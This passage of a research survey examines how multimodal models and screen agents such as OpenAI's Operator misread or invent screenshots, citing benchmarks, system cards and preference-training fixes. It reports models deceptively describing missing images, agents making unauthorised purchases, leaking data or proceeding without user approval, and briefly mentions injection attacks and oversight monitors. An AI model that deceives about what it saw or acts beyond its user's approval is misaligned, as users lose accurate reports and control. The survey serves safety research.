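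Reasoning length is only part of the explanation. When Liu and colleagues varied the length of the models' reasoning, accuracy generally rose and then fell as the reasoning grew longer. Mathematical problems benefited from longer reasoning than perception tasks did, but leaving the reasoning empty hurt both. Models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone also did better on perception than models that first copied worked examples, so some of the damage may come from the additional training, regardless of an answer's length.

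Later studies of the same problem mostly agree. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that the key reason accuracy drops late in long reasoning is most likely that models use the image less as they go on. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) reports about five times as many hallucinations when models reasoned by loose association as when they reasoned normally. While writing the final answer, the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image and relied heavily on its own earlier text.

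But some false statements in a chain of reasoning come from faulty reasoning about an image the model has read correctly. *MIRAGE* (Dong, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark unrelated to Phantom-0 despite its name, collects questions on which models make this kind of error.

Larger models are less concerning. Liu and colleagues found that they generally balanced reasoning and perception better. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's perceptual errors from 3.7% to 1.7%, although it raised errors about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. A model can answer the perceptual questions by carefully reading the context it receives, so the perceptual error rates are only a rough guide to how well it reads screenshots.

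In tests by Asadi and colleagues, extended thinking raised accuracy both with and without images. A better score after longer reasoning therefore does not prove that the model made more use of the image.

### Training models to admit that an image is missing

Developers can reward a model for admitting that it has no image to look at. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes giving gpt-5-thinking tasks that it could not complete and rewarding it for saying so. Some were coding tasks without the necessary network access, some depended on tools that OpenAI had disabled, and others asked about an image that was not available.

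OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and gave the questions to two of its models. It classified 87% of the responses from the earlier model, o3, as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents what the model did or thought, which includes reporting a value from a chart the model wasn't given.

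This large drop is good evidence that honesty training can carry over from text to images. The same approach reduced deception from 47% to 17% in coding tasks and from 61% to 11% in tasks with broken browsing tools. However, the training included questions with missing images, so the result does not show that honesty training on text alone would have been enough. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in other ways, which may explain part of the drop.

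The improvement did not extend to every kind of image. In the Phantom-0 tests, GPT-5 wrote a complete radiology report on a nonexistent chest X-ray.

Later models also lost much of the gain. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) compares two of them on the missing-image test. When the prompt set strict rules for the answer's format, such as "Only output an integer", the deception rate was 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 88.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With more lenient rules, the rates were 34.1% and 54%.

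OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2's tendency to follow instructions when they conflicted with declining to answer. This cannot explain the whole increase, since the rate also rose by 20 points under the lenient rules. Deception in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can evidently become more honest overall while becoming less honest about missing images.

Newer models have since replaced these and may have quite different rates. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for deception on prompts representative of ordinary conversations. Such tests give a realistic average, but they are poor at detecting a fault that appears only when an image fails to arrive, which is presumably rare.

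### Preference training without the pictures

Taking images out of training helps explain how a model might learn to neglect them. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a widely used form of preference training. Each example has an image *m*, a question *q*, a preferred answer *A* and a rejected answer *B*. DPO gives each possible answer *y* a reward:

*r(m, q, y) = β log [π(y | m, q) / π₀(y | m, q)]*

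Here *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, *π₀* is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and *β* is a constant that controls how far the model may move away from that copy. Training then minimises the loss:

*L = −log σ(r(m, q, A) − r(m, q, B))*

The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models are identical, so both rewards are zero and the loss is about 0.69. When the preferred answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's, the loss is about 0.31.

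The image appears in the formula, but the model does not have to use it. For example, if the preferred answers in the training data are usually more cautious, the model can lower the loss by becoming more cautious whatever the images show.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *MDPO*. They trained two versions of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on the same 10,000 preference pairs, one with the images and one without. They then tested both versions with images on MMHalBench, a hallucination benchmark in which GPT-4 grades answers from zero to six. The version trained without images did as well as the other, or slightly better.

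Ordinary DPO had raised the model's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was only a small gain to lose. The experiment shows that this training taught the model almost nothing about using images, but not that the finished model ignored them. It also covers just one small model and one dataset.

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, found a related pattern with DPO and two of its variants. When they removed a helpful caption from the input, the trained models' preference for a correct answer over a hallucinated one barely changed. This is weaker evidence about images, because the picture was still in the input, and a model that can already see an object needs a caption less.

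### Repairs, and problems with the repairs

Wang and colleagues added a second loss, in which the question and answer stay the same and only the image changes. The altered image *m′* is a random crop of the original that lacks much of its content:

*L(image) = −log σ(r(m, q, A) − r(m′, q, A))*

A model can lower this loss only if its answers depend on the image. A third term, called an anchor, discourages the model from making the preferred answer less likely, which ordinary DPO allows as long as the rejected answer becomes even less likely.

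The full method, mDPO, raised Bunny's score to 2.96 and cut its hallucination rate from 58% to 42%, while ordinary DPO cut it only to 56%. Without the image term, the score was 2.36. The biggest improvement came on questions that wrongly assume something about the picture, where Bunny scored 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. A screen agent faces the same kind of question when a user asks it to click a button that does not exist. The tradeoff was that the model mentioned fewer of the pictured objects on another benchmark, where the share fell from 75.6% to 67.4%.

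Later papers found faults in this kind of repair, one of them mathematical. The full DPO reward contains another term, *β log Z(m, q)*, where *Z* is a sum over every possible answer and is too large to compute. In ordinary DPO this does no harm. The two answers share an image and a question, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. When the images differ, a remainder survives:

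*β log [Z(m, q) / Z(m′, q)]*

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) object that mDPO and similar methods leave the remainder out. Suppose the visible part of the formula favours the correct image by 0.4 and the remainder is −0.6. The true difference is −0.2, so the model still favours the wrong image, but the loss treats the correct preference as learned. In a controlled comparison, Deng and colleagues found that the mismatch lowered the score by 1.97 points with one set of training images and by 0.56 with another.

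Another objection is that mDPO's image term never directly compares a right answer with a wrong one. The 2025 paper's alternative, SymMPO, pairs two similar photographs that have different correct answers to the same question. The model learns to prefer each answer for the photograph it fits. Each comparison is then between two answers about the same image, so the troublesome term cancels again.

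The contrasting images can also be too easy to tell apart. Many methods generate them with an image generator or retrieve them from a collection, and these images often differ from the original in style and background. Deng and colleagues argue that a model can reject such an image without checking the detail that matters. They used an image editor to change only one detail, such as an object's colour or presence. Their method, IC-VCO, shows the model both versions together and specifies which one to answer about.

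They compared the methods on two open models with 7 billion parameters, using the edited images for training. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the SymMPO score is for a version without one of its usual loss terms.

| Training method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.40 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 62.02 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO | 62.11 | 66.13 |
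| IC-VCO | 63.35 | 66.82 |

The mathematical fault seems to make little difference in practice. mDPO performs about as well as SymMPO, and on LLaVA-OneVision even ordinary DPO comes within a point of the best result. The comparison does not include a test like Phantom-0, so it does not show whether any of these methods would help a model detect that an image is missing.

### When the screenshot never arrives

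None of these studies tested a screen agent with a missing screenshot, so applying their results to agents is an inference. Asadi and colleagues make the same inference when they warn that an image can fail to upload or drop out of a larger agentic workflow, and that the model may then invent one and carry on.

In the earlier example of a console with a production row and a staging row, suppose the agent asks for a new screenshot and the application reports success but attaches no image. The conversation still contains the user's request and perhaps the agent's earlier description of the table. The agent could plausibly report that it sees the staging row and click where it expects that row's bin to be. If the table has changed in the meantime, the click could land on the production row's bin. The agent could just as easily put an invented observation in an email.

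Two features of agents might make this more likely than in an ordinary chat. Their instructions often describe them as looking at a screen, and similar prompts pushed mirage rates above 90%. They also have to reply with an action in a fixed format, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's deception rates were highest under strict formats. But a screen agent, unlike a model facing a benchmark question, can take another screenshot. Developers could reward it for doing so, as OpenAI rewarded admissions of failure. A robot whose camera fails may have less time to try again.

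When a screenshot is blank rather than missing, the model receives an image and may recognise that the page is empty or still loading. A half-loaded page may be the most dangerous case, because the visible half makes the rest easy to guess. Phantom-0 covers neither blank screenshots nor half-loaded pages.

Refusal training and confirmation requests would fail here for the same reasons as with a misread row, and the agent's reasoning would describe a row that sounds real. But a missing image is one of the easiest perception errors for an external check to catch. The application can verify that it attached a file, and a few lines of code can test whether every pixel is the same colour.

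For less obvious failures, Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's responses with and without the image. They report that a system of heart-imaging models with such checks had no mirages and kept its diagnostic accuracy, even though the individual models still had mirages. A screen agent could do the same for a risky click by working out the coordinates twice, once with the screenshot and once without it. If the coordinates match, the screenshot may not have influenced the choice.

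This would raise false alarms, for instance when a familiar dialog always has its OK button in the same place, and it would require another model call. Developers would probably reserve it for actions that are hard to undo. It would also miss the errors in the binding experiments, where the model uses the picture but misreads it.

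## OpenAI's Operator and the mistakes it made on everyday tasks

Benchmarks like these show that models misread or invent images, but they don't measure how often an agent does harm during ordinary work. OpenAI published an early count of such harm in January 2025, when it released Operator, a screen agent that used a web browser to order groceries, make reservations and buy tickets. Anthropic had already started a test version of a similar product in 2024, according to Fortune (2026).

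Operator's error rates are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o-based model in May 2025 and moved its abilities into a new product, ChatGPT agent, two months later. The error count is still useful because OpenAI ran the test without safeguards and listed the worst mistakes one by one.

### Thirteen errors in 100 tasks

In OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the agent's safety tests, the company describes giving it 100 prompts like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could easily have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI judged the other five to be irreversible to some degree, or possibly severe:

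- Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- On two occasions, it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

OpenAI does not report how many of the 13 errors began in perception. Operator could have misdirected the email because it misread an address or clicked the wrong name in a list of contacts, but it could also have read every name correctly and guessed wrong about which of two people the user meant. It could have chosen the wrong date by misreading a calendar or by miscounting the days until next Tuesday. OpenAI mentions that Operator had trouble with calendars, so a misreading is plausible but not confirmed.

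The sample is also small. If the 100 prompts were a random sample of users' tasks, the true rate of serious errors could easily be anywhere from 2 to 11 per 100. The prompts were not quite a random sample, because OpenAI wrote them before the product had any users.

### Strings that the model could not read

The best evidence of misreading comes from tests of whether Operator could help someone do something dangerous. One task was to find the genome of a particular Ebola virus in a public archive and report its first 60 letters. Operator reached the right page in all ten attempts but never gave the right answer. OpenAI attributes the failures to misread or miscounted characters.

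Operator had no such trouble with ordinary English. In another task, it had to log in to a DNA supplier's website and copy out a sentence about uploading sequences, which it did correctly in all ten attempts. This is probably because the surrounding text helps more in English than in DNA. A model that cannot make out one letter of "sequences" can infer it from the rest of the word, but a missing letter in a genome could be any of four, and the letters around it give little indication of which.

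A single misread character is also enough to make a long string wrong. If a model reads each character correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all 60 characters right in about 55% of attempts. At 95% per character, it will succeed in about 5%.

OpenAI saw the same weakness when it tested whether Operator could acquire money and computing power on its own. Some of these tasks involved API keys, which work like passwords for programs, or Bitcoin wallet addresses. Operator almost always read these strings off the screen, and it made mistakes. It could have copied and pasted them or sent them straight to a file.

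Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, or 30% with more detailed instructions. GPT-4o did so in 86%. OpenAI had adapted the task for Operator to run on a full desktop, which GPT-4o presumably did not have to look at. Since Operator was built from GPT-4o, a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. Misreading is only part of the explanation, because Operator also made errors when editing text on the screen and sometimes used up its remaining time trying to fix them.

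Copying and pasting would prevent many of these errors because it preserves every character even if the model misreads them, though the agent would still have to select the right string. Even when the agent types the string itself, wallet software rejects nearly every mistyped Bitcoin address, because addresses contain check characters, and a mistyped API key usually doesn't work. A misreading is most dangerous when the wrong string is also valid, as with the two database rows whose identifiers differed by one character.

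The misreadings also affected OpenAI's assessment of the agent's dangers. Operator succeeded at 1% of the biological tasks, and OpenAI rated the risk as low. Some of the failures came from misreading strings, so the score is weak evidence of what a similar agent could do once it reads them well.

### Was a mistake misalignment?

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by who might be misaligned. The user might ask for something harmful, a website might try to manipulate the agent, or "the model might be misaligned", which OpenAI explained as the model making a harmful mistake.

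"Misaligned" here has the broader, behavioural sense discussed earlier. A reader might object that anyone told Operator was misaligned in 13 of 100 tasks could easily imagine an agent with goals of its own.

The grouping was practical, because a confirmation request can stop a wrong email whether the agent misread a name or a malicious web page supplied it. But a single count of misaligned outcomes is harder to interpret, because it doesn't separate honest mistakes from strategic misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the two can also be hard to tell apart when a monitor sees only the agent's actions.

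### Asking the user first

OpenAI's main remedy was to train Operator to ask for approval before completing an action with outside effects, such as sending an email or making a purchase. OpenAI tested this on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. OpenAI estimated that this reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

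That estimate seems to assume very attentive users. A confirmation request stops an error only if the agent asks and the user notices the problem. If the agent asks 92% of the time, users have to notice about 98% of the errors it asks about to reach a 90% reduction. OpenAI does not report testing whether they did.

Users may find it hard to notice such a mistake, because the agent bases its confirmation question on its own reading of the screen. In one published example, a user asked Operator to delete all the emails under a "GitHub Notifications" label. Operator replied that it had selected them all and asked whether to proceed. OpenAI describes the accompanying screenshot as showing GitHub notifications, an email about a team meeting and two selected emails. There is no sign that Operator had selected the wrong emails, but a user could check only by looking at the screen.

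Some errors do show up in the wording of Operator's confirmation requests. If Operator misunderstands the user and asks whether to set a reminder for Thursday, a user who wanted Tuesday will object. But if it misreads the screen and clicks on Thursday instead of Tuesday, it will still ask about Tuesday, and the user will probably agree. Confirmation is therefore much better at catching misunderstood requests than misread screens.

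### How many serious errors would remain

According to OpenAI's figures, Operator made five serious errors in 100 tasks without safeguards. A 90% reduction would leave roughly 0.5 per 100, or 5,000 in a million tasks.

The result depends heavily on the user. Let *r* be the share of errors for which the agent asks for confirmation, and *d* the share of those that the user notices. Then:

*remaining errors per 100 tasks = 5 × (1 − r × d)*

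OpenAI (2025) reports that the next version of the agent, o3 Operator, had a higher confirmation rate on the same test, at 94% overall and 100% for financial transactions. The table shows the difference this would make per million tasks.

| Errors the user notices when asked | Agent asks 92% of the time | Agent asks 94% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 98% | 4,920 | 3,940 |
| 50% | 27,000 | 26,500 |
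| 0% | 50,000 | 50,000 |

These numbers are only an illustration, scaled up from five errors in one small test. They depend on the assumptions that the agent is as likely to ask when it is wrong as when it is right, and that the newer model made as many underlying errors as the older one, though it may have made fewer. Still, the comparison suggests that once an agent asks most of the time, helping users notice errors would do more good than making it ask slightly more often.

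### Watching the agent, or keeping it away

On some websites, such as email services, OpenAI required the user to supervise Operator in what it called watch mode. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the page.

Watch mode addresses the weakness of confirmation because the user sees the same screen as the agent and can read it independently. However, software can detect that a user is active on a page, but not that they are checking which box the agent ticked. The user may also see a wrong click only after it has happened, which is too late if the click deletes something. An agent also saves its user little time if it needs constant supervision.

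OpenAI also trained Operator to refuse some legitimate tasks in which a mistake could have serious consequences, including bank transactions. In a test with artificial examples, it refused 94% of such tasks. Unlike ordinary refusal training, this helps with misread screens, because an agent that never opens the transfer page cannot misread the account number. It also makes the agent less useful.

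### What changed in later models

ChatGPT agent kept all three measures. Once it entered a sensitive context, such as a user's email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a confirmation rate of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, compared with 90.8% for the original Operator and 92.1% for o3 Operator. The two Operator figures are lower than those OpenAI had published before, and the card does not explain why.

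OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For the most critical actions, the rates were 100% for financial transactions and for changing who can access a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. But the new agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 92% and 98% for the two versions of Operator.

According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, the agent could in some cases ask for the user's input and then carry on without getting a response.

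In March 2026, OpenAI changed how its models decide when to ask users for confirmation. It had previously trained a single confirmation policy into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training the model to follow a written policy that it receives with its instructions. OpenAI can correct this policy quickly, and developers can adapt it to their own products, so the protection partly depends on what each developer writes.

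On a new version of the confirmation test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 100% for both financial transactions and high-stakes messages, and 94% for other actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published a month later, gives 100%, 98% and 94% for the same three categories. These scores measure how often a model asks when it should, but not how often it asks needlessly. An agent could get a perfect score by asking about everything, and its users might soon start approving requests without reading them.

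By September 2026, OpenAI was measuring the outcomes of agents' actions as well as their requests for confirmation. It tested models in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging and sales software. The tasks were deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and resources that looked alike, but each task had a safe solution. OpenAI counted how often the models caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a disclosure of data.

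| Model | Misaligned outcomes without the confirmation policy | With the confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut bad outcomes by roughly 60% for the three GPT-5.6 models but by only about 12% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. The policy may have helped Astra less because Astra already avoided most of the actions that the policy requires a model to ask about. The remaining errors may be ones in which nothing prompts the model to ask, such as when it misreads a screen. But differences this small could also be chance.

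Operator made 13 errors in 100 tasks that resembled everyday use, while Astra's error rate was 3.0% on tasks that OpenAI designed to cause trouble. Because the newer tasks were harder, the real improvement may well be more than fourfold. The tasks with similar resources resemble the problem of telling apart two neighbouring rows in a table. However, OpenAI does not separate misread screens from misunderstood instructions or poor judgement, so the effect of better perception is still unknown.

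Later that month, OpenAI launched "dots", agents powered by Astra that run continuously on their own cloud computers. On an even harder selection of workplace tasks, the dots had a severe misalignment rate of 0.84%. Because this figure covers only severe cases, it is not comparable with the 3.0%.

Dots can contact their users by text message, email or Slack, and they are meant to work while the user is doing something else. A user who gets a confirmation request on their phone may be unable to see the agent's screen, and would then have to rely on the agent's own description.

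## HalluClear and what benchmarks say about why screen agents fail

OpenAI counted its agents' harmful mistakes without separating misread screens from misunderstood instructions. Other researchers have tried to separate the two by recording what went wrong in each failed run. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the delivery company Meituan published *HalluClear* in April 2026. It defines these errors exactly, measures how often three agents make them, and trains those agents to make fewer.

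### Blaming an agent only for what it could have known

A screenshot shows only part of a computer's state, a situation researchers call partial observability. For example, two browser tabs might show identical tables, one connected to a live database and the other to a test copy, with nothing on either page to tell them apart. An agent that picks the wrong tab makes a serious mistake that it could not have prevented by looking more carefully at the screenshot.

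*HalluClear* therefore compares an agent with the best possible agent that has the same information. That information, written *s̃*, consists of the current screenshot, the user's instruction and the history of earlier steps. An action *a* is a hallucination if two conditions hold:

- *π(a | s̃) > π(a\* | s̃)*
- *Q(s̃, a\*) − Q(s̃, a) > δ*

Here *a\** is the best action, given *s̃*. *π* is the probability the agent assigns to an action, so the first condition means the agent prefers *a* to *a\**. *Q* is the expected reward from taking an action and then continuing as well as the available information allows. The second condition means *a* is worse than *a\** by more than a tolerance, *δ*.

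In the console with a production row and a staging row, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.7 to clicking production's bin and 0.3 to clicking staging's. The expected rewards are 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, and the tolerance is 0.2. Clicking production's bin is a hallucination because the agent prefers it even though its expected reward is lower by 0.8, which is more than the tolerance.

If the row names are cut off, each of the two bins is equally likely to be the right one, so clicking either has an expected reward of 0.5. But if the agent could scroll to reveal the names, scrolling would be the best action, and preferring to click a bin would be a hallucination even if the guess turned out to be right. The definition therefore covers unjustified confidence as well as false beliefs, which is useful for safety.

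It also shows why some test answers are unfair. A dataset's recorded answer may depend on information the agent never had, such as the page's underlying code. If two situations look identical, are equally common and need different buttons, the best possible agent will succeed only half the time. *HalluClear* attributes those failures to the environment.

Nobody can compute what the best possible agent would do, so human experts stand in for it, seeing only what the agent saw. Another limitation is that the reward measures only progress on the task, so unless someone adds a penalty for damage, deleting a production database scores no worse than clicking on the wrong menu and failing.

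### Eight ways to get a step wrong

The researchers collected agents' failures on recorded phone tasks and grouped similar ones into four types of perceptual error and four types of reasoning error.

| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Perceptual: state of the screen | Three digits of a PIN are already on the screen, but the agent thinks it still has to enter the third. |
| Perceptual: existence of an element | The agent reports a back arrow in an empty corner and clicks there. |
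| Perceptual: attribute of an element | The agent has to move a slider to change a photo's tint, but it clicks a button instead. |
| Perceptual: relation between elements | The agent has to find 8 p.m. on Sunday, May 5th in a timetable and picks the wrong cell. |
| Reasoning: instruction | The current instruction is to click the first slide, but the agent tries to open the settings. |
| Reasoning: context | The agent types something other than the text in the instruction. |
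| Reasoning: logic | The agent decides to go back to find a meeting's details, although going back does not lead there. |
| Reasoning: facts | The agent has to check the weather in Paris but chooses Parinacota, a village in Chile. |

The invented back arrow is a perceptual hallucination in the sense used so far. The relations category covers most misbinding, but it also includes clicks that miss their target, as when the agent means to open a three-dot menu and clicks on empty space. Overlooking an element counts as an attribute error, because the researchers think the agent usually looks at the element but fails to recognise it.

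Some cases fit several types. One agent wrote that it would click a map's "Layers" button, then clicked elsewhere on the map. It may have mistaken something else for the button, misjudged where the button was, or chosen coordinates that did not match its reasoning. The researchers allowed up to three labels for cases like this.

One of the factual errors also matters for security. An agent had to paste a web address it had copied earlier, but its record of previous steps did not contain the address, so the agent made one up from text on the current screen. The researchers liken this to an injection attack, in which text on a page controls what an agent does. No attacker was involved in this case, but one could plant such text deliberately.

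Other errors may be harmless. If the instruction is to go back to the previous screen, the agent can click a back arrow or use the phone's own back command. If the instruction is to click the back button on the screen, using the phone's command counts as an error, even though it may have the same result.

### Testing the judges

The researchers used other models to judge the agents' responses, and they tested these judges first. They labelled a set of responses by hand and asked seven models to assign each one to an error type or to "no fatal hallucination". A judge's credibility is the share of responses for which it chose one of the experts' labels:

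*credibility = matching responses / all responses*

HalluClear chose Gemini 3 Flash (81.4% credibility), Seed-1.8 (68.8%) and Qwen3-VL (60.0%) as judges. The main evaluation only required them to identify correctly whether a response contained a hallucination. On that easier question, they had agreed with the experts 89.8%, 78.7% and 76.0% of the time, respectively.

These scores are probably somewhat too high. When several judges disagreed with the experts about a response, the experts reviewed it again and could add the judges' label if all the experts found it reasonable. This is a sensible way to correct mistakes, but it means the judges were scored partly against labels they had suggested. Agreement also depended on which expert wrote the labels. Seed-1.8 matched one expert's labels 73.6% of the time and another's only 52.5%.

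### Training agents to describe the screen first

As a remedy, *HalluClear* makes the agent state what it sees before it decides. The format follows "observe, orient, decide, act", a decision cycle from military strategy. The agent describes the screen's layout and main elements, relates them to its goal and chooses an action. It then checks the action against its reasoning.

Training used 3,000 worked examples with reasoning written by a larger model, then 6,000 samples for reinforcement learning. The table gives results for three open models with 7 billion parameters. The hallucination rates are based on Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts. ScreenSpot-Pro is a separate benchmark in which a model has to locate elements in high-resolution screenshots of professional software.

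| Agent | Hallucination rate, before and after | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5%, 25.0% | 22.6%, 31.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5%, 21.3% | 38.5%, 43.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3%, 21.7% | 43.8%, 48.8% |

The researchers chose requests that tend to cause errors, so the hallucination rates don't estimate how often agents hallucinate in ordinary use. The rates also depend on which model is the judge. Before training, GUI-Owl did much worse than UI-TARS when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, but the two were almost level under Seed-1.8, at 39.0% and 38.5%.

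The agents also made different kinds of errors. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, made more perceptual errors, most often about relations between elements. UI-TARS, which was trained to operate screens, made fewer perceptual errors but more often ignored the instruction for the current step. The researchers suggest that specialised training may have made it overconfident. If so, training that reduces an agent's perceptual errors could also make it less likely to follow instructions.

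Describing the screen accounts for only part of the improvement. Training Qwen2.5-VL on worked examples without the new format achieved more than half of the total reduction in its hallucination rate, bringing it to 39.2%, but lowered its ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy from 22.6% to 17.3%. Adding either the new format or reinforcement learning raised accuracy only to between 18% and 19%, while adding both raised it to 31.3%. For GUI-Owl, the format produced nearly all of the gain without reinforcement learning.

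The agent's description of the screen may still be false. During reinforcement learning, the agent earned up to two points for using the right format and up to two for the right action. No part of the reward compared the description with the screenshot, so an agent could get full marks for a false description followed by a correct click.

*HalluClear* did not measure harmful actions. The agents responded to recorded screens, so their clicks had no effect, and the hallucination rate does not reflect how much damage a click would have done.

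### How other studies assign blame

Several other studies looked at why agents fail. Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVQA*, gave 22 models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from five areas, including robotics, games, and web pages and apps. They also analysed a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers. *COCOABENCH* (2026) tested six models on 153 tasks that combine vision, web search and programming, and examined 712 failed runs.

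*EGOUSEBENCH* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on choosing products, finding videos and bookmarking places on copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. In some tests, the agents also received video of the user's surroundings, similar to footage from smart glasses. Choi and colleagues, who reported the high rate of misread screens for GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, also tested that model on two other benchmarks.

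| Study | What it counted | Labels per failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers about web pages and apps | One | 78% grounding errors |
| *COCOABENCH* | Labels from 712 failed runs by six models | One or more | 54% reasoning and planning, 29% visual, 17% tool use |
| Chen and colleagues | 82 labelled failures by four models without video | One | 90% wrong item chosen, no perception errors |
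| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini's failures on OSWorld tasks | One or more | 82.6% planning or understanding, 73.1% misread screens, 67.1% hidden operations, 27.5% grounding errors |

These shares are not comparable, partly because the studies would describe the same mistake differently. One such mistake would be an agent clicking the bin icon in the production row when it was trying to delete the staging row.

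- Gupta and colleagues would probably call this a grounding error, because the agent understood the goal but chose the wrong element.
- Choi and colleagues would agree only if the agent's reasoning had named staging's bin.
- *HalluClear* would probably label it a relation error, whether the agent confused the two bins or missed the right one.
- Chen and colleagues would call it a linking error, their term for choosing something on a page that conflicts with the request.

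The tests also make some errors more likely than others. Half of the questions about web pages and apps in *AgentVQA* come from two datasets in which every answer is a place to click, and some of the wrong options are only a few pixels from the right element. If a model understands such a question, almost the only mistake it can make is choosing the wrong place. The 78% figure is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble pointing precisely, but it does not mean that 78% of a web agent's failures would have this cause.

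The absence of perception errors among the 82 failures in *EGOUSEBENCH* is even less informative. Chen and colleagues define a perception error as acting on a visual detail that the video of the user's surroundings contradicts. These failures come from tests without video, so none of them could count as a perception error. The agents also received a text list of the elements on each page and could select one by its ID, so they did not have to work out where to click. When the same four models received live video, perception errors made up about 13% of their labelled failures.

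The true share of misreadings in *COCOABENCH* could be higher or lower than 29%. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw a text record of each run without the screenshots. It could recognise some misreadings from the agent's answer, as when an agent gave the height of a point on a mountain route as 8,710 metres instead of 8,690, but it would have had trouble noticing that an agent had confused two buttons. It also had instructions to include any cause that partly fitted, and the visual category covers gaps in knowledge, such as mistaking Lana Del Rey for Taylor Swift in a photo.

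*MIRAGE-Bench*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), classifies faulty actions by what they contradict: the instructions, the history of the task or the current observation. The researchers stop a task at a point where agents tend to go wrong and judge the next action. This makes it easy to compare models at the same decision but does not show how often an agent would reach that point in ordinary use.

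Shares can also be misleading within a single study, because a model can make fewer visual errors than another even when those errors make up a larger share of its failures. In *COCOABENCH*, visual problems made up 32% of the labels for GPT-5.4 and 25% for the much weaker Qwen3.5. GPT-5.4 had 96 failed runs and Qwen3.5 had 139. If each failure had one label, that would be about 31 visual errors for GPT-5.4 and 35 for Qwen3.5.

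The same model can fail in very different ways on different tasks. Choi and colleagues found grounding errors in 27.5% of cases on OSWorld, which covers desktop software, and in 70.0% on WebForge, which covers websites. They attribute the higher rate on WebForge to the many small targets on web pages. Desktop software more often hides commands inside menus, and the rate of failures to find these commands was 67.1% on OSWorld, compared with 8.0% on WebForge.

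### Lucky guesses

Studies of failed runs leave out mistakes that happen to end well. In one *EGOUSEBENCH* task, a user asks for the candy next to a blue bag, but the bag has a different candy on each side. GPT-6.1 Terra asked which one the user meant. Gemini, Doubao and DeepSeek chose the candy on the left without asking. All four passed, because the left one was correct.

Chen and colleagues audited 78 successful runs and found that in 69 of them the agent made its final choice while the user's request could still have meant different items. Under *HalluClear*'s definition, a guess can be a hallucination whenever asking would have been clearly better. A wrong guess about candy is easy to correct, but guessing between two bin icons could destroy a database.

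### How often do these errors do harm?

*OS-Harm*, by Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues (2025), is closer to a test of harm. Its 150 tasks on a simulated desktop cover harmful requests from users, malicious instructions planted in content, and unprompted unsafe behaviour. The agents carried out many of the harmful requests and occasionally took unsafe actions on their own.

The unprompted cases are the most relevant here, but they do not give a rate of harm from misread screens, because poor judgement may also cause unsafe actions. The benchmark is also too small to measure rare accidents. If an agent caused serious harm once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 150 tasks would miss it about 86% of the time. The models in the study, such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old now.

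The rate of harm depends on how often an agent misreads something, how often the misreading affects a consequential action, and how often nothing stops that action. Suppose an agent misreads the screen in one of every 1,000 actions, one in 50 of those misreadings affects a consequential action, and safeguards catch half of these. The agent would do harm once in 100,000 actions. If many copies of it together performed ten million actions a day, 100 of those actions would be harmful.

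The failure studies provide some evidence about the first of these three numbers but almost none about the other two. OpenAI's early test of Operator is more useful for judging severity.

### Is better vision solving the problem?

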